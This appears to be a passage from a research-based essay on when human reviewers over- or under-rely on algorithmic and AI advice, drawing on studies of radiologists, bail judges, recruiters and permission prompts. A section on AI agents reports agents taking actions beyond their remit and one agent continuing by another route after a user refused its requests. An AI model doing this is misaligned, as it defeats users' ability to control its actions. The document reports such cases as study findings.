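The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at fifty examples of its output.

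Most of the radiologists (159) diagnosed 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice. Another 33 each diagnosed 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings to forget the earlier ones. The other 35 diagnosed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings showed how seeing the AI's prediction changed a doctor's diagnosis of the same patient.

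Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers based a reference diagnosis on the judgments of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital. The specialists studied each X-ray and patient history and estimated the probability of each condition. If their average was above 50 per cent, the researchers counted the condition as present. A radiologist's error is the gap between her probability and this reference. If she gives 30 per cent to a patient counted as having the condition, her error is 0.7. The main analysis covered two broad conditions, patches in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the area around it, and the average error for them was 0.22.

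Seeing the patient's history reduced radiologists' average error by 4.0 per cent, or about 0.009 on this scale, which is a small but statistically significant effect. The five specialists had read the same histories, so part of the gain may come from radiologists and specialists drawing the same conclusions from them, whether right or wrong.

The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce the radiologists' average error, with or without the patient's history. Yet the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, as measured by *AUC*, so most of them would have done better by copying its answer. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. The AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would have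 scored 0.88.

When the doctors could see the AI's prediction, their own probabilities were 18.3 per cent closer to it. Few thought the AI inaccurate, and paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. The average effect on diagnoses combines two opposite effects. The AI improved diagnoses when it was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when its prediction was uncertain.

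### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors, which are easiest to see in odds. A doctor who thinks a condition is 20 per cent likely gives it odds of 1 to 4. If she then learns something that is eight times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it, she should multiply the odds by eight, which gives 8 to 4, or a probability of 67 per cent.

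Suppose that the new evidence is the AI's prediction, and that the AI has noticed something she missed. The radiologists in the experiment behaved roughly according to this formula:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's multiplier)

If the evidence is independent, both weights should be 1. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the doctor goes from 20 per cent to only 34 per cent. They call this *automation neglect*, the opposite of automation bias.

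The other error is *correlation neglect*, the habit of treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients have a condition, and the doctor sees a shadow that is four times as common among them as among the rest. The odds that her patient has the condition rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 per cent. If the AI has found the same shadow and nothing else, its prediction adds no new information and she should stay at 50 per cent. If she treats it as an independent second opinion, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by four again and reaching 80 per cent.

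In this case, automation neglect partly offsets the error of double-counting the shadow. If she gives the AI a weight of only 0.26, her estimate is 59 per cent instead of 80.

Correlation neglect can even move a doctor's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow a 60 per cent chance of having the condition, but gives this patient 30 per cent. That is reassuring, and the doctor should lower her estimate. If she instead compares the 30 per cent with the 20 per cent rate for patients in general, she will raise it. This mistake may be why uncertain predictions did harm.

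Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how correlation neglect should affect them. They then compared the actual effect of showing the AI's prediction with the effect it would have had on an ideal reader. Negative numbers mean a smaller error.

| Expected effect of the AI on someone who double-counts | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
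| Helps | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Could help or harm | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Harms | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero, while the ideal reader's error would fall by about 0.08, roughly a third of the average error. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and other models of the radiologists' reasoning might also fit. But no model in which people use evidence correctly can explain why extra information made some diagnoses worse.

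### Results from newer studies

Because CheXpert is old, the experiment is weak evidence about how accurate current systems are. It is better evidence about how people combine an AI's output with what they already know, and later work supports its findings on that question. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports automation neglect in a separate experiment on how AI recommendations change people's beliefs. A new analysis of the radiologists' data also gave suggestive evidence that the two experiments share other patterns.

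Radiologists may change their behaviour as they get used to a system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of these findings, while others accepted nearly all.

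Each radiologist read nearly twice as many scans per month, while the speed of diagnosis and patient mortality did not change. The study suggests a benefit for the hospital's workflow, but it can't show whether the radiologists learned when to trust the AI or stopped checking it. The unchanged mortality is reassuring, but mortality is a coarse measure of whether diagnoses improved.

### How an accurate AI can make a person less accurate

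Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate when the new information in an AI's estimate outweighs the harm from double-counting shared evidence. In their model, a person estimates a number, such as next month's sales, using a general expectation, some evidence of her own and the AI's estimate. These have *precisions* *p*, *h* and *a*, respectively. Precision is one divided by variance, so a more precise source has smaller errors. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

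She knows how precise each source is, but she treats her own evidence and the AI's as independent. The mean squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1 / (*p* + *a*)
- person with AI: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*.

In the last formula, 1/*T* is the error she would have if the sources really were independent, and the other term is the cost of the overlap. If *p* and *h* are both 1 and she already has 60 per cent of the AI's evidence, the errors are:

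| AI's precision (*a*) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Ideal person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

With the weak AI, she does slightly worse than she would alone. With an AI as good as she is, she does better than either would alone. With the strongest AI, she does better than she would alone, but worse than if she had copied its answer. Someone who allowed correctly for the overlap would benefit in all three cases.

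Amin and colleagues prove that when the overlap is less than half, even a weak AI helps. When it is more than half, the AI helps only if its precision is greater than (*p* + *h*)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 in this example. Above a higher limit, here 75 per cent overlap, the person with the AI never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

These limits would be different for the radiologists because, unlike the person in the model, they did not give the AI its full weight. Amin and colleagues also conclude that a good enough AI will eventually do better alone, but this assumes that people never learn to account for the overlap.

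If the furniture chain's marketing director studies last year's sales and then reads a forecast based on the same sales, she may count them twice. She won't count the promise to the department store twice, because it isn't in the model's data. She could start with the forecast and change it only for facts that the model lacks.

Independent evidence is especially valuable for rare events, as another example from Amin and colleagues shows. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags her, she has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease. If both flag her on independent evidence, the chance is 83 per cent. But if they always flag the same patients because they rely on the same spot on the same scan, the chance is still 6.5 per cent.

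### Judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied the everyday decisions of 62 bail judges in 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges decided whether a defendant would go home or stay in jail before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new offence.

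An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores based on facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended jail for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations for release and 54 per cent of its recommendations for jail.

The judges also had information that the algorithm didn't use. Their report on each defendant included a detailed description of the charges, an address and a telephone number if he had one, and sometimes an officer's warning that he was a threat to others. Judges generally decided from the report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

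A fair test has to separate accuracy from leniency. A judge who releases more people may see more misconduct simply because she accepts more risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

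Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail because of a judge's override, which raises the selective labels problem again. Angelova and colleagues dealt with it by using the roughly random assignment of defendants to judges within each shift.

Among defendants below a certain risk score, some judges release 85 per cent and others release nearly all. Judges are assigned at random, so their groups of defendants are similar. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. The line's height there is an estimate of the misconduct rate if every defendant below that score had been released. The researchers repeated this for a range of scores to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each judge's release rate.

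On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm. After allowing for chance differences between judges, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and they report the same figure in the journal version.

They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than a random choice of whom to release. The estimated misconduct rate for all defendants, including those in jail, was 14.7 per cent, so a court that released people by lottery would expect that rate however many it released. Among the people the judges released, the rate was 15.9 per cent. The 69 per cent figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with about six for the 90 per cent figure.

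The method depends on extending the lines correctly. Many judges released almost everyone with a low score, so the lines did not have to be extended far. When the researchers extended them only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the most favourable outcomes for the judges beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Counting only violent offences, or weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, gave similar results.

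Other courts may have worse algorithms or better judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court. Judges who received the scores followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not receive them. Following the algorithm in every case would have produced more errors than judges made without it, partly because it recommended cash bail too often. Overriding a recommendation is more likely to help when the recommendation is poor.

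### What the better judges seem to have used

The remaining 10 per cent of judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did better than the algorithm. This was probably not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half. The researchers could not reliably identify each of these judges, so they compared a stronger group, all those with more than a one-in-ten chance of beating the algorithm, with the rest.

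The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar risk scores, and used the recorded data in much the same way. To test whether private information explained the difference in their performance, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded data alone. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as the metals retailer's salespeople had. The stronger judges did better than theirs, which suggests they knew something useful that was not in the data.

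The weaker judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing than the stronger judges to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had a warning on their report, although both did predict misconduct. In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic facts such as race.

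The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Such a case gave the judges almost no evidence about later defendants. A marketing director who has just been through a scandal could easily make the same mistake and cancel several harmless campaigns.

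The stronger judges' advantage may not have come only from better prediction. They used cash bail less and were more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. If these measures prevented some misconduct, they would explain part of the advantage. That would still be a reason to keep a judge involved, since the algorithm's recommendations did not include treatment, but it would not show that the judge could tell more accurately who was dangerous.

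Experience did not distinguish the stronger judges from the weaker ones. The only background characteristic clearly related to performance was earlier work in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the stronger group. A court therefore could not identify its best judges by seniority. It would have to record their overrides and check what happened afterwards.

### Child-welfare staff who noticed wrong scores

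People may be better at noticing that an algorithm has failed than at improving on one that works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decided whether the county should investigate each report. To help them decide, an algorithm gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20.

A technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some inputs, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later worked out the correct scores. The workers had changed their decisions since the county introduced the tool, so they were paying attention to it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

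The staff did not know about the fault, but they had other information, including what the caller had said and the family's records, and could notice when a score did not fit it. A call worker who sees a low score next to a long history of serious reports only has to recognise that something is wrong. The bail judges had a different task, because a judge who overrides a correctly calculated score has to predict better than a formula that is usually right.

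The study shows that people using an algorithm's advice did not follow it blindly, and that the county would have acted on more of the wrong scores if it had automated the decision. It does not show that every override protected a child, because the researchers judged the displayed scores against the scores the algorithm should have given, and even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate of risk.

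### People with AI compared with the better of the two

These studies cover only three professions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The meta-analysis compared the combination with whichever of the two was better alone.

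On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. This is a demanding test, because a person can do better with an AI than alone and still do worse than the AI, as happens with the strongest AI in the example from Amin and colleagues. People with an AI usually did better than people alone.

When people were more accurate than the AI, combining the two beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. On decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, combinations did worse than the better of the two. Gains were significantly greater on creative tasks, such as writing, though far fewer experiments had tested these.

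The average is only indirect evidence about context, because it mixes experiments in which people had private information with experiments in which they saw the same data as the AI. It also covers only experiments published before July 2023, and current AI systems are much more capable. If the pattern still holds, people working with better AI would more often do worse than the AI alone, except where the person knows something the AI does not.

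Later work has mostly tried to explain such losses. Amin and colleagues show that double-counting alone can produce them. They also cite a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) showing that, without data on how two sets of predictions relate, no method of combining them can guarantee a result better than both, except under restrictive conditions. A company that wants to combine its managers' forecasts with a model's therefore needs records of past cases that include both forecasts and the outcome.

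Newer analyses of the radiologists' data have examined which doctors benefit most from AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicts who will benefit. However, Daniel Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy. The marketing director could get a more realistic idea of hers by writing down her prediction before she sees the model's, then comparing both with actual sales.

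## When do reviewers simply accept what the system says?

A signed approval doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the file, and if the system's advice was good, the outcome doesn't show it either. Researchers therefore usually measure deference by deliberately putting errors into the advice and counting how many people accept them. They first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine.

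Reviewers do not always defer to the system. Some approvers at Starbucks Korea signed without opening the attachment, but the radiologists who worked with CheXpert gave the AI too little weight. A company that relies on human review needs to know what leads reviewers to each error.

### Errors planted in the advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. With each image they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

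| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital would probably soon stop using a real product that made so many errors, so these figures do not show how often radiologists give wrong ratings in practice.

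The form of the advice may explain why these radiologists deferred when those in the CheXpert experiment did not. CheXpert gave probabilities, which a doctor still has to turn into a diagnosis, whereas a doctor can copy a suggested rating as it is.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of physicians in both groups consulted the model, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because the researchers planted the errors, it matters little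 here that GPT-4o is now an old model. However, the physicians had no real patient in front of them, so they had fewer chances to notice that something was wrong.

In a more recent study, *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a language-model system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught large errors more often, spotting 55 per cent of those that were four points out but only 29 per cent of those that were two points out. The experts also had their own ratings, which they rarely changed. This protected them from errors they had missed, but it also meant that they made little use of the system when it was right.

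### Less effort with a better system

A reviewer who expects the system to be right has less reason to check it. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models this with a recruiter who can accept the system's recommendation or make the effort to judge the candidate herself. For simplicity, the model assumes that effort always leads to the right decision. She makes the effort only if the chance that the system is wrong is high enough to justify it.

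Suppose she checks whenever the chance that the system is wrong is above 10 per cent. If the system misjudges 12 per cent of candidates, she checks every one and makes no mistakes. If it misjudges 8 per cent, she checks none and makes eight mistakes per hundred candidates, so the more accurate system leads to worse decisions.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was and let them practise on the first 12 applications. The main results cover the other 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

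| | No AI | AI with 75% accuracy | AI with 85% accuracy | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in accuracy, between 75.4 and 74.4 per cent, could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI also did better on a ten-point scale that counted confidence as well as accuracy, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

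Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The recruiters also read different descriptions of their AI, one of which mentioned "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so the wording may have affected them as much as the percentages. His main objection is that the better AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time, so in his view the recruiters interfered too much. This is a good argument for automating a task in which the person has no private information, but it is weaker for the furniture chain, whose model has no record of the promise to the department store.

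Reviewers who make less effort for years may also lose the skill to check. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" to current AI. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is to step in. Experiments on this long-term effect are scarce. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm.

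### A recommendation as an excuse

A reviewer may believe that the system is wrong and follow it anyway, because a mistake is worse for her if she made it against advice. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) expresses this as a formula for a decision-maker who chooses between a risky action and a safe one, such as launching a campaign or holding it back.

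In the 400-launch example, stopping a harmless launch costs 50,000 and running a harmful one costs 300,000, so the marketing director should stop a launch if the chance of harm is above one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

Now suppose that the model has recommended the launch. If she stops it and it turns out to have been harmless, she will have to explain herself to the sales department, which she minds as much as losing the chain another 150,000. She will now stop the launch only if the chance of harm is above

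(50,000 + 150,000) / (50,000 + 150,000 + 300,000) = 40 per cent.

When the chance is between 14 and 40 per cent, she lets a campaign run that the chain would want her to stop. At 25 per cent, each launch loses the chain 37,500 on average. She judges the risk correctly, so better information about it would not solve the problem. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes make no recommendation, especially when its prediction is uncertain, so that the person has no advice to go against.

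A cancelled campaign leaves no outcome to blame the director for, so she may be influenced more by what happens if she lets a harmful one run. In that case, she can say that the model recommended it. Albright calls this "cover" in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* and found signs of it among bail judges in Kentucky.

Before June 2011, the judges heard about each defendant in a short telephone call, which included an algorithm's rating of his risk as low, moderate or high. The state legislature then passed a law recommending release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words. They already knew the risk level, so the recommendation gave them no new information about the defendant. If they had used the algorithm only as a source of information, their decisions should not have changed.

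Albright compared the change for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The recommendation increased the use of lenient bail by 50 per cent. Judges departed from the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

Judges plausibly followed the recommendation because it gave them cover from blame, but it came from the legislature, and they may have followed it out of respect for the law. A marketing director has no such reason to follow a sales model. Albright also quotes a school therapist who said of a similar algorithm, "I'd feel nervous about the liability", a worry that would apply in a company too.

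People may react much less to a score that comes without a recommendation. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, taken at random from one of two equally accurate models. The models gave different scores to more than 70 per cent of applicants, but an applicant's chance of admission hardly depended on which score the officer saw.

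The university used the scores mainly to help officers decide where to focus, and no score led to automatic rejection. Officers also had essays and letters of recommendation. The result shows that experts with their own evidence and no default to follow can be hard to sway. The officers' decisions weren't necessarily good, since they may have ignored a useful score.

### Too many cases to check

Some reviewers accept what the system says because they have no time to check it. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. Software picked out claims in which the test did not match the diagnosis, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each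 claim, or about 100 hours in all, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The company said the system speeds up payment for routine tests, that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that the software does not use AI. The last point fairly corrects accounts that call this a failure of AI. But it does not explain how a doctor could exercise any judgment in 1.2 seconds, and a patient can still have to pay for a test she has already had.

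*AI agents*, language models that carry out several steps on their own, can overload a single user in the same way. Many agents ask for permission before they change a file or run a command, and people who see too many requests stop reading them. Researchers call this approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that had access to users' files. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do to the files. For example, a user who allows an agent to run a short installation script also allows any code hidden inside it.

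These reports cover only things that went wrong, so they cannot show how often people approve a harmful action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of the rate. Participants saw permission requests for 745 actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do, and they approved 371, or about half. The share ranged from 40 to 67 per cent across the three versions of the experiment. It was highest among people who had written their own permission rules in advance, though they saw only the actions that their rules referred to them.

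Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because each participant had at most seven of these actions to judge. Some people may have approved them because the requests looked like ordinary steps in the task.

Software that treats past approvals as a sign of trust could make matters worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps approving requests may be tired, acting from habit or under pressure to deliver. Refusing does not always stop the agent either. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on by a different route.

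### Giving the system the same weight every time

A conscientious reviewer with plenty of time can still defer when she shouldn't. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied a habit they call *naive advice weighting*. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and they use the same weights whether or not they know something that the algorithm lacks:

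final prediction = *w* × own prediction + (1 − *w*) × algorithm's prediction

Suppose the furniture chain's planner always averages the software's forecast with her own, so that *w* is one half. The software forecasts sales of 400 dining chairs in both March and April, and she expects 300 in each month. In March she has private information, because a hotel group that usually buys 100 chairs has closed. In April she has only a feeling that business is slow.

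| | Software | Planner's own view | Her final forecast | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March (hotel group has closed) | 400 | 300 | 350 | 300 |
| April (only a feeling) | 400 | 300 | 350 | 400 |

She defers too much in March and too little in April. Changing the weight *w* does not solve this, because her error is 100 × (1 − *w*) in March and 100 × *w* in April. Any change that reduces one month's error increases the other's by the same amount.

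The habit is especially dangerous when decisive information is rare. If the planner has it in a share *s* of cases, and the gap between the two predictions is always the same size, her mean squared error is proportional to

*s*(1 − *w*)² + (1 − *s*)*w*²

which is smallest when *w* equals *s*. If she knows something decisive in one case out of 200, the best constant weight for her own view is therefore 0.5 per cent. In March she would lower the forecast by half a chair. Someone who had correctly learned how little her own opinion usually adds would defer almost completely in the one case where she was right.

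Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the first, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They did tend to use a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This reduced the error by 25 per cent, because people were better at judging when to depart from the algorithm. In the third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. This reduced the error by 34 per cent.

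With this method, the planner would start from 400 in both months and ask what information she has that the software lacks. She would subtract 100 in March for the hotel group and nothing in April.

A list of the model's data may not be enough. Even when Sroginis told her students that a forecast already included the promotion, they adjusted for it again. The method is also harder to use when the effect of the private information is difficult to quantify. The director can't say how much the anniversary of the fire will affect sofa sales. But she should be wary of a compromise between her view and the model's recommendation, since a smaller campaign would still fall on the anniversary.

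### Rejecting advice that is right

The recruiters with the perfect AI made the opposite error. Their instructions said that its recommendations were right more than 99 per cent of the time. They could have accepted every one and made almost no mistakes, but the recruiters' own decisions were right only about 85 per cent of the time.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, some with access to a language model and others with only the usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with access to the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access gained little of the benefit it could have provided. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may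 have asked the wrong questions or not asked at all.

People can be less willing to accept a system's verdict when it is more confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 members of the public written statements, such as accounts of a car accident, with a fictitious AI's verdict on whether each was true. People followed an AI with 89 per cent accuracy more than one with 54 per cent. But the more confident the verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that the writer had lied. Their changes either made the AI's performance worse or had no effect.

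Part of the reason was that people overestimated their ability to detect lies. Loconte and colleagues also suggest that people hesitate to accuse someone of lying. A marketing director may feel a similar reluctance if a system flags a colleague's campaign as offensive. She could be too quick to accept a recommendation to launch or dismiss a warning, since both let her avoid an argument.

### Seventeen false alarms for every catch

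Even a good reviewer will usually be wrong when she objects to a campaign, because harmful campaigns are rare. Suppose that 1 campaign in 200 is harmful, and that she catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 campaigns, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| She flags it | 3 | about 50 |
| She approves it | 2 | about 945 |

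That is about 17 false alarms for each error caught. At the rates in *EduPanel*, where the experts caught 44 per cent of errors and objected to 10 per cent of correct ratings, there would be about 45.

The reviewer's colleagues could easily conclude that she is bad at her job, because her judgment is correct for about 95 per cent of the campaigns, while someone who approves everything unread is correct for 99.5 per cent. If the company measures reviewers by how often they are right, or by how rarely they delay a launch, it rewards them for deferring to the system. At 50 campaigns a year, she also sees a harmful one only about every four years.

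Improving the system makes this problem worse. If the chain's software removed half of the harmful campaigns before they reached her, she would raise about 33 false alarms for each harmful campaign she caught. The company would be safer, but her objections would seem even less worthwhile.

Whether 17 false alarms are too many depends on what the chain does with a flagged campaign. If it cancels each one, the three catches save it 900,000, but the false alarms cost it about 2.5 million in lost profit. If it postpones each one by a week, at 5,000 each, the 53 delays cost about 264,000, much less than the 900,000 saved. This assumes that the harmful campaigns would do no damage a week later, which is true of a sale on the anniversary of a fire but not of a campaign that would offend people on any day.

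### Why seven approvers are not seven checks

A company might try to make up for weak reviewers by adding more of them. If seven people each have a 50 per cent chance of missing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven miss it is

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8 per cent.

But suppose all seven depend on the same approval form, which has a 50 per cent chance of leaving out the launch date. They all notice the anniversary if the date is there, and none of them do if it is missing. Each person still has a 50 per cent chance of missing the fault, but the chance that all seven miss it is also 50 per cent, so seven reviewers are no more likely to catch it than one. This may be closer to what happened at Starbucks Korea, where seven people approved Tank Day.

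Most companies are probably somewhere in between. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the approvers share a blind spot of this kind, and their mistakes are otherwise independent, the chance that all seven miss the fault is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 10.6 per cent.

With 20 approvers it would still be 10 per cent.

Extra approvers may also make each person less careful, because each can assume that someone else has read the file. If each of the seven has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault for this reason, all of them will miss it 48 per cent of the time, even if their mistakes are independent. One careful reviewer who missed half of all faults would do about as well.

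Seven careful, fully independent approvers would create a different problem. If each flagged 5 per cent of harmless campaigns and any one of them could stop a launch, together they would stop 30 per cent of harmless campaigns. A marketing department that lost that many would soon press the approvers to object less often.

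## Which kinds of review catch errors of timing and reputation?

A reviewer can approve a badly timed campaign for several reasons. The marketing director may know that Monday is the anniversary of the fire and still defer to the model. She may know it but not think of it while reading the file. Perhaps only a colleague knows the decisive fact, or it becomes news after she has approved the campaign. A form of review that addresses one of these problems may not address the others.

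| Form of review | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides before she sees the AI's answer | She gives way to the AI | More time on every case |
| The reviewer reports only what the model lacks | She redoes the model's work, less consistently | She has to know what data the model uses |
| The company sends her only some of the cases | She has too many to read properly | She may never see the case that needed her |
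| The system flags a case without giving advice | The fact is not on her mind | False alarms |
| A named person checks the campaign just before launch | The fact is new, or nobody looked it up | Somebody must be on duty, and some launches slip |

Researchers have run experiments on all of these except the check before launch, for which the nearest evidence comes from hospitals. Some of the experiments concern pricing, but none measured whether reviewers stopped a tactless or badly timed campaign.

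### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has to write down her own decision before seeing the system's can't simply copy it, and a disagreement gives her a reason to look again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this alongside two other ways of making people think in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

In one study, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested an answer and explained it, but in a quarter of the questions it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate, which participants could see in the photograph.

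Some people saw the suggestion at once. Others first had to decide for themselves, wait 30 seconds, or click a button. The table gives the share of answers in which people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

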